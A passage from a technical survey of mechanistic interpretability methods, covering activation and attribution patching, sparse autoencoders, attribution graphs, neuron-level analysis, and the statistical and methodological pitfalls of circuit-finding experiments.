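| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

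The correction works very well for indirect objects in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the one-step version doubles the error because the patch is so large that the second-order term overshoots. For factual recall, no method comes close to exact patching, possibly because replacing the original word with a random one is too large a change for any gradient-based estimate.

An estimate can get the size of each component's effect wrong and still rank the components usefully. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20 most important heads, and the correction recovered all 20. Head 4.11 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it to 12th.

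Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to flag scores that may be unreliable. They divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate, which gives 4/4 = 1 for y = h², and flag a score when the ratio is high. In one GPT-2 test, correcting only the flagged components gave 97 percent of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28 percent of the computation.

### Learned features in place of neurons

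After a faster search returns a list of heads and neurons, researchers must still work out what each one does. Neurons were considered hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls an image-model neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He also recalls a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer language model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

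The leading explanation was superposition, which Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (*Transformer Circuits Thread*, 2022) reproduced in small artificial networks. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This works if few concepts are active at once. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two terms. Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is only one possible cause of it.

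Two neurons can represent three concepts using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). All three concepts change the first neuron and two change the second, so neither neuron stands for a single concept. But an activation of (−1, 1.73) points along the second direction, with a strength of 2.

A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions without labels. It is a small network that researchers train on a model's saved activations:

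f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The list f usually has many more entries, called features, than the activation x. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ, which favours an accurate reconstruction x̂ with few active features. In the example, an autoencoder that had learned the three directions would turn (−1, 1.73) into the features (0, 2, 0). A researcher can then intervene on a single feature by changing its value and adding that change, multiplied by the feature's direction, to the activation.

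Autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made it predict text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Circuit analysis needs autoencoders at many layers, which may make the predictions even worse.

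Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem by writing each activation as the sum of its features and the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so the model behaved exactly as before until they intervened. They then scored the features and errors for importance, using attribution patching or integrated gradients, and kept the highest-scoring ones. For subject-verb agreement, circuits built from features needed far fewer components than circuits built from neurons.

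Marks and colleagues also used the features to repair a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses. In its training biographies, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. A person inspected the features in the classifier's circuit and picked out those related to gender, which the researchers then switched off. The classifier did much better afterward on biographies in which gender no longer predicted profession. This is good causal evidence that the chosen features mattered to the classifier, though it doesn't show that the features are the model's own basic units.

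### Graphs of a substitute model

Anthropic took this approach further in 2025 with attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described in *Circuit Tracing*. Their main tool, a transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input, so researchers can substitute it for the layer. In the team's preferred version, a feature at one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later feed-forward layers.

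Replacing a model's feed-forward layers with transcoders produces a substitute that only partly agrees with the original. To study one prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the transcoders go wrong, so that the substitute gives exactly the original output. They also fix the attention weights at their values on that prompt. The interactions between features are then linear, so a feature's effect on a later one is its value multiplied by a fixed weight. The researchers draw all the large effects as a graph from the prompt to the answer.

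One well-known graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to lead to "Austin".

However, this graph describes the substitute model, whose transcoders may reach the right output by steps the original never takes. The error terms may also contain an important part of the computation, and the graph cannot explain why the heads attended where they did, because their attention weights were fixed in advance. To check a graph, researchers have to change the original model's activations along the feature directions. For the Dallas prompt, they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This supports the claim that the model represents the state as an intermediate step between the city and the capital.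 It is weaker evidence that every arrow in the graph is correct. Makelov and colleagues had also shown that a direction can control an output without being the one the model normally uses.

### A common test

By 2025, researchers had many methods for finding circuits and features, but most methods had their own tasks and scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a shared benchmark, *MIB*, with two parts. The first tests whether a method can find the components and connections that carry out a task. The second tests whether a method can find where the model represents a given variable from a known algorithm, and uses interchange interventions to score the result.

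The best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods and those that use gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. For finding variables, the best was distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation from examples of the right behaviour. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the unrotated entries of the activation. Distributed alignment search has an advantage over autoencoders because it is given the variable to look for, while their features are learned without reference to the task. But the autoencoders' failure to beat the unrotated entries is harder to excuse, because they were meant to provide better units.

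A method's results on such a benchmark also depend on its aim. Zhang and Wang found that GIM, which was designed to find faithful circuits, scored single heads less accurately than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons.

### The case for going back to neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Part of their evidence came from the subject-verb agreement tests used for sparse feature circuits, where a circuit of about a hundred feed-forward neurons was enough to control a model's behaviour.

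Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, offers his essay as a working hypothesis. He attributes the tangled neurons of early image models to flaws in the models' design and to weak tools, and thinks that what looks like superposition is mostly neurons extending their range to neighbouring concepts. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself". Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of these sides had one main job, 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. He adds that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included.

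*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. The researchers zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in each forward pass, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 percent. Most of what these neurons contribute therefore comes from a small number of strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. However, a small rise in prediction error can hide a larger loss of ability, a problem Bushnaq also raised about autoencoders.

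They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in several ways. A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, they ablated the neuron and substituted values that a model had predicted from the description alone. In text where the neuron is strongly active, this undid 73 percent of the damage that a substitute could have undone. The ablation test, unlike the first, shows that the description captures something the rest of the network depends on.

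These results come from one model, but inneratom-ai (2026) ran the same kind of ablation on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measuring how many neurons each had to keep per token for its error to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest, still well above the 7.8 percent that Tigges and colleagues had kept. The largest Gemma 3 has so many more neurons, however, that it needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. So even if larger models use a smaller share of their neurons, an explanation of any one prediction has to account for more neurons.

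Earlier researchers had mostly labelled a neuron by what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, also examines the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes to the answer "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but the neuron's output is the same.

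They tested their account by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. This fits the evidence of Hochman and colleagues that factual recall is spread over several layers, and it means that being able to describe single neurons doesn't make a fact easy to remove.

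In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that adding neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods, but that neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

### Reading activations again

A probe is a good tool for detecting harmful text because a detector only has to be accurate, whether or not the model uses the information the probe picks up. Considerations like this prompted Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind to change direction. The team turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on specific safety problems, where it could measure progress on a concrete task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, recommended trying simple methods first, including probes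 and plain prompting. Earlier that year, the team had reported that ordinary linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests.

Other researchers began to use language models to interpret activations. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Activation Oracles, which are models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about their own activations. The researchers tested them on tasks very unlike their training, such as identifying misbehaviour that fine-tuning had introduced into a model. In such a test, the researcher knows the right answer and can score the oracle's answer against it. A correct answer shows that the information was available in the activations, as a good probe score does, but because it is in fluent English, it can easily sound like an account of the model's reasoning.

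Natural language autoencoders, which appeared in May 2026, check their descriptions during training. One language model describes an activation in writing, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The description replaces a sparse autoencoder's list of features. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have preserved much of the original's information, which is more than a probe for a single property can show. But a close match is not a causal test. The description may capture most of the activation but miss the small part that determines the output, include true details that the model being studied never uses, or contain false statements that happen to help the second model. To test for these problems, a researcher can change one phrase in the description, rebuild the activation, patch it into the original run, and see whether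 the output changes as the new phrase implies.

In July, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) combined reading with intervention in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens lists the concepts that a model is close to putting into words at a given layer. It applies a matrix for that layer, made by averaging gradients over many token positions, and then uses the same final scoring step as the logit lens. Like attribution patching, it relies on gradients, but it averages them over many texts, so the result may not suit a particular text. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, some positions have very noisy gradients that distort the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a matrix to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It was better than the original lens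 at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the representations they had found with the lens, to test whether the model used them when it reported on its own processing or reasoned to an answer.

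## What a patching result does and does not show, 2023 to 2026

The result of an exact patch depends on how the experiment is set up, and fast estimates of that result have the same limitation. Two researchers who patch the same head in the same model may find different effects if they alter the prompt differently, copy the activation in opposite directions, or score the output on different scales. In 2023, researchers began measuring how much these choices matter.

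### Noise or another word

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. The first adds random noise to the subject's embeddings, as Meng and colleagues did in causal tracing. The second replaces the subject with a similar one of the same length in tokens. They collected 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time, at the subject's last token, in GPT-2 XL.

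The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, as in the original study, but the peak was hardly visible with replaced subjects. Zhang and Nanda varied the number of layers they restored together, and the peak was always two to five times as high with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacing words gave the sharper result, so they did not conclude that noise inflates effects in general. Still, much of the peak's height evidently depended on the noise, and the peak had been the main evidence that middle feed-forward layers recall facts.

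They also returned to the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. In prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", they either added noise to the second "John" or changed it to "Mary", then restored one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows how many heads of the published circuit they detected when they measured the effect on the probability of the right answer. It leaves out the heads that Wang and colleagues had called fuzzy.

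| Group of heads | Word replaced | Noise added |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| S-inhibition | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Duplicate token | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Neither method came close to finding the whole circuit, and both missed most of the name movers, which write the answer.

Noise also made head 0.10, one of the fuzzy heads, seem to do harm, although it normally helps by attending from the second "John" to the first. Zhang and Nanda found that this attention pattern had largely disappeared in the noise experiment. The head is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy embeddings directly. They took the loss of the pattern as tentative evidence that noise disrupts mechanisms that work normally on real text. When "Mary" replaces "John", by contrast, the result is still an ordinary sentence, and the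 name movers attend as usual with the two names' roles exchanged. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words.

### Probability or logit difference

When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by replacing words, they detected one of the two negative name movers by measuring probability and both by measuring the logit difference. Probability can hide harmful components. Suppose the logit difference in the corrupted run is −3. If only the two names were possible, the right one would have a probability of 4.7 percent. Restoring a helpful head that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability to 26.9 percent, a gain of 22 points. Restoring a harmful head that subtracts 2 lowers it to 0.7 percent, a loss of only 4 points.

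The logit difference can also mislead when a patch simply damages the model. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that such damage makes all answers more equally likely. The logit difference then rises from −3 towards 0, as if the patch had restored something. This is one reason they advise checking the two logits separately. Accuracy is worse for exploring a model, because several heads may each contribute to an answer, but accuracy reflects only the one whose contribution happens to change which answer comes first. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several measures, which takes little compute compared with running the model. When the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

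### What a faithfulness score measures

Researchers who test a whole circuit have more choices to make. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, single connections or entire paths
- which value to substitute
- which token positions to alter
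- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, including those of Vig, Meng, Wang, Conmy and their colleagues, and no two had made the same six choices.

The substituted value changes what the circuit has to do. If a researcher replaces the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over prompts of the same form, the averages keep whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. If the researcher uses zeros, the circuit has to supply the common information as well.

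The direction of patching also affects the faithfulness score. If a researcher gives everything outside the circuit corrupted values, clean information can reach the output only through the circuit. If the researcher instead restores the circuit's heads in a corrupted run, the heads' clean outputs can also travel along connections that the circuit does not include. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

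The difference can be large, as in two tests of the indirect object circuit. When Wang and colleagues replaced all the heads outside the circuit with averages, the logit difference fell by 0.46. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, kept the circuit's 26 heads but gave each of the others its output on a single corrupted prompt, and the logit difference fell by 1.44. The two tests also used different prompt samples and treated token positions differently, so the substituted value may not account for the whole gap.

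### Noising and denoising

Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run, and the researcher looks for what breaks. Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run, and the researcher looks for what recovers. Causal tracing is a form of denoising, while most recent work on circuits uses noising. Heimersheim and Nanda used logic gates to show that the two methods can give opposite results.

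Suppose components A and B feed into a third component, whose output is the network's output. The third component is either an OR gate, which outputs 1 if either input is 1, or an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both are. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches A alone.

| | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Output in the clean run | 1 | 1 |
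| Output in the corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Output after noising A (A = 0, B = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Output after denoising A (A = 1, B = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of noising A | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of denoising A | 1 | 0 |

Noising components one at a time misses both inputs of an OR gate, and denoising them one at a time misses both inputs of an AND gate. In a transformer, two heads that do the same job resemble an OR gate, and a head that depends on an earlier head resembles an AND gate.

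Heimersheim and Nanda also imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds both the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" corrupted. Restoring the neuron brings back the full behaviour because its clean value already reflects what the earlier layers did. If denoising a late component restores the behaviour, then its activation is sufficient on these prompts, but the earlier components may still matter.

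### Interaction effects

Vaidyanathan and colleagues worked out exactly how the two directions are related. If Y is the output, the effects of patching one component are

noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(noised)

denoising effect = Y(denoised) − Y(corrupted)

and subtracting the second from the first gives an interaction term:

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(denoised) − Y(noised) + Y(corrupted)

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR gate and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the AND gate. The noising effect is always the denoising effect plus the interaction, so it is 1 − 1 = 0 for OR and 0 + 1 = 1 for AND. When the rest of the model is running on the clean prompt, the component contributes less if the interaction is negative and more if it is positive.

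Researchers use different names for these quantities. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. Vig and colleagues followed Pearl's older usage in their 2020 study of gender bias and called the denoising effect the natural indirect effect.

An interaction can also arise without a gate, whenever the output curves. For example, the output might be (m + b)², where m comes from the patched component and b from the rest of the model. Both are 0 in the corrupted run, and in the clean run m is 1 and b is 2. The output is 9 in the clean run, 4 after noising m, 1 after denoising it and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising has an effect of 5 and denoising an effect of 1, so the interaction is 4. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction in a transformer depends on how far the component moves, how far the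 rest of the model moves and how sharply the output curves between them. In this example, the interaction is the product of the three, 1 × 2 × 2, where the last 2 is the second derivative of the square.

Noising and denoising should therefore agree when the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar. On several tasks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head once by noising effect and once by denoising effect. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings means that they are identical.

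| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

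In the agreement task, the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. In the last two rows, noising and denoising would identify almost unrelated sets of important heads.

More similar prompts remove much of the interaction, but they are not always the better choice because they can also hide part of the mechanism. If the two prompts differ only by swapped names, a noising experiment would leave all four induction heads of the indirect object circuit out of the top 26, because those heads respond to a repeated name and both prompts contain one. If one prompt has three unrelated names instead, head 5.5, one of the four, rises to second place.

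### Name movers and their backups

The interaction term helps explain why researchers had trouble finding some of the heads in this circuit. The table gives the effects on the logit difference in GPT-2 small, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts with unrelated names. Ranks among all 144 heads are in brackets.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
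| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.08 (12) | −0.02 (128) | −0.10 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 (7) | 0.45 |

The name movers behave like inputs to an OR gate. Restoring one in a corrupted run helps a lot, but removing one from a clean run does little harm, and removing head 9.6 even helps. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers show the same pattern, ranking between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising, so a researcher who noises one head at a time will overlook most of them. The induction and previous-token heads behave like inputs to an AND gate, and denoising makes them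 look almost irrelevant.

This explains the low noising scores, but not which heads take over from which. If heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 took over from the name movers, their effects should grow when the name movers are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all three name movers, and the effects of these heads barely changed. Head 10.2's noising effect, however, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24, although its interaction term is close to zero. That term measures how much a head's effect depends on the rest of the model as a whole, so researchers still have to ablate heads in groups, as Wang and colleagues did, to find out which other heads are responsible.

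Groups of heads also interact in ways that scores for single heads cannot show. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name once those 26 heads are ablated.

Some benchmarks use small transformers compiled from known programs, and Conmy and colleagues had tested their search algorithm on models of this kind. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such models and found practically no interaction in 99 of them. A method that recovers the right circuit in a model with so little interaction may still fail in GPT-2.

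### Activations that no input produces

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues use geometry to show how a patch can create an activation that the model never produces by itself. Suppose the activations for one kind of input have two entries and fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Copying the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

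Real interventions have this problem too. Grant and colleagues tested adding the difference between two average activations, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and using distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

Such a difference is harmless if later layers ignore it. It can also give the expected answer by the wrong route, as in a small network that Grant and colleagues built by hand. The network outputs "A" when the sum of its three hidden units is above zero:

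| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To turn the first B into an A, a researcher adds the difference between the two classes' averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The answer changes to "A" as predicted, but entirely through unit 3, which is never active on a real input. The dormant direction in the dispute over subspace patching was a similar case. A patch can also change a unit's activity in a way that has no visible effect on the prompts in the experiment but changes the answer in another context, and researchers can't test every context.

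As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty during distributed alignment search that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that should have the same meaning. Applied to Wu and colleagues' price-comparison experiment on Alpaca, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, rotations learned with the penalty also transferred better to new classes.

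The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful differences, and a smaller difference can still activate a hidden unit. Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell the two kinds apart. Their hand-built network shows that the error can occur, but not how often it affects published results. They say explicitly that finding unusual activations does not make a study's conclusions wrong.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

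Even if every patched activation were realistic, the results might fit more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example based on an OR gate. A network copies its input X to A and B, then outputs A OR B. A researcher looks for a circuit that gives the right output when everything outside it is set to 0. A alone passes this test, as do B alone and the two together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but doesn't decide between A and B.

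Intervening on A and B separately distinguishes the candidate circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. A circuit containing only A fails in the same way when the researcher sets B to 1 instead. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result. In a large model, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

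*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* looked for such ties in trained networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned to compute whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

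Many different circuits reproduced this network's answers perfectly, and a single circuit often had several consistent interpretations. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, and each scored 100 percent at more than one location in the network. Interchange interventions rule out more explanations than ablation does, as in the OR example, but here they did not distinguish between the two algorithms. Sutter and colleagues had proved that unrestricted non-linear maps can fit almost any algorithm, which pointed to a similar problem, but the ambiguity here arose without such maps.

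How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* acknowledges that researchers might accept any explanation that lets them predict or control a model, so several could be useful at once. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs needs evidence that rules out the others. Choosing the simplest explanation often helps, but it cannot decide between two that are equally simple.

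The toy networks may also be a poor guide to the number of rival explanations in a language model. A larger model has more components that could form alternative circuits, but it also handles far more inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail. No one can list all the candidate explanations for a model like GPT-2, so no one knows how many would fit.

### Samples of prompts

Circuit studies usually average each component's effect over a set of prompts and then report one circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much that circuit would change with different prompts. They began with exact patching of each connection in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. When the effects were estimated with attribution patching, the standard deviation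 often exceeded the average.

They then used these estimates to search for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts at random from the original dataset with repeats allowed. They measured the overlap between two of the resulting circuits as the number of connections both share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.561, about what two circuits of 25 connections each would have if they shared 18.

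Circuits from newly generated prompts (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799) overlapped more than circuits from bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample reuses the original prompts but typically contains only about 63 percent of the distinct ones, so it acts like a smaller dataset.

The method's settings also mattered. Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the search on the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on about 20 percent of prompts. Yet one of these six had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit of the seven, a difference that a researcher would have missed by trying only one version.

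Some of the instability is less troubling than it looks. On the indirect object task, the circuits found in the same model had between 3 and 12 connections, but all of them disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts, so they were bad explanations whichever connections they contained. An average effect can also be estimated precisely even when the effect varies between prompts. In the study of interaction effects, the denoising effects of 22 of the 26 circuit heads varied by more than their average size, but 1,000 pairs of prompts were enough to estimate the averages precisely. The variation does limit how well the average predicts the effect on any one prompt.

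Méloux and colleagues tested only one family of gradient-based circuit search methods, and ran exact patching only in GPT-2 small. They also distinguish instability from the problem of rival explanations. A circuit may be unstable because several circuits fit equally well, or only because the researcher used too few prompts or too rough an estimate.

### Networks with random weights

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Activity in parts of the salmon's brain seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The neuroscientists had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance.

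*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study and proposes an equivalent test for neural networks. The researcher applies the same method to copies of the network with random weights and counts how many copies score at least as well as the trained one. With B random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number scoring at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 copies, p is just under 0.05 if none match.

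The paper applied this test to probes. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of 100 random copies on any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only on the middle layers. These experiments provide no direct evidence about patching, and for causal methods the paper relies on other work, including the toy networks above and the non-linear maps of Sutter and colleagues.

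Simple patching passed the random-network test when Vig and colleagues applied it to a GPT-2 with random weights and found a total effect close to zero. Methods that search through many candidates or learn a flexible map are more likely to find an apparent result in a random network. Passing the test shows only that a result depends on training, and a trained network may still have several circuits that fit equally well.

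### Checks and the errors they catch

Most of the papers recommend specific precautions, and each guards against a different mistake.

| Check | Error it catches | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt prompts by replacing words | An effect that appears only because noise broke the model | Zhang and Nanda |
| Use the logit difference, and inspect both logits | Harmful components that probability hides, or damage that looks like recovery | Heimersheim and Nanda |
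| State exactly what the ablation removes | A faithfulness score that mainly reflects the method | Miller and colleagues |
| Patch in both directions and measure the interaction | Missing backup heads, or heads that depend on others | Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
| Compare patched activations with natural ones, and vary the context | The expected answer arriving by a route the model never uses | Grant and colleagues |
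| Report every explanation that fits equally well | Presenting one of several tied circuits as the only one | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
| Rerun the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples | A circuit that depends on which prompts were in the dataset | Méloux and colleagues |
| Repeat the analysis on random networks | A result that the method would produce without any training | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |

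For bootstrapping, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. They found an average of 0.561. They also advise repeating the search with different settings and different corruption strengths.

A researcher who is still looking for ideas doesn't need all of this, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its demands. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend different prompts for exploration and confirmation. Prompts that differ in one small respect help a researcher discover what a single head responds to. To confirm a circuit, the researcher should vary everything the explanation mentions, noise all the components outside the circuit at once, and check whether the behaviour persists.
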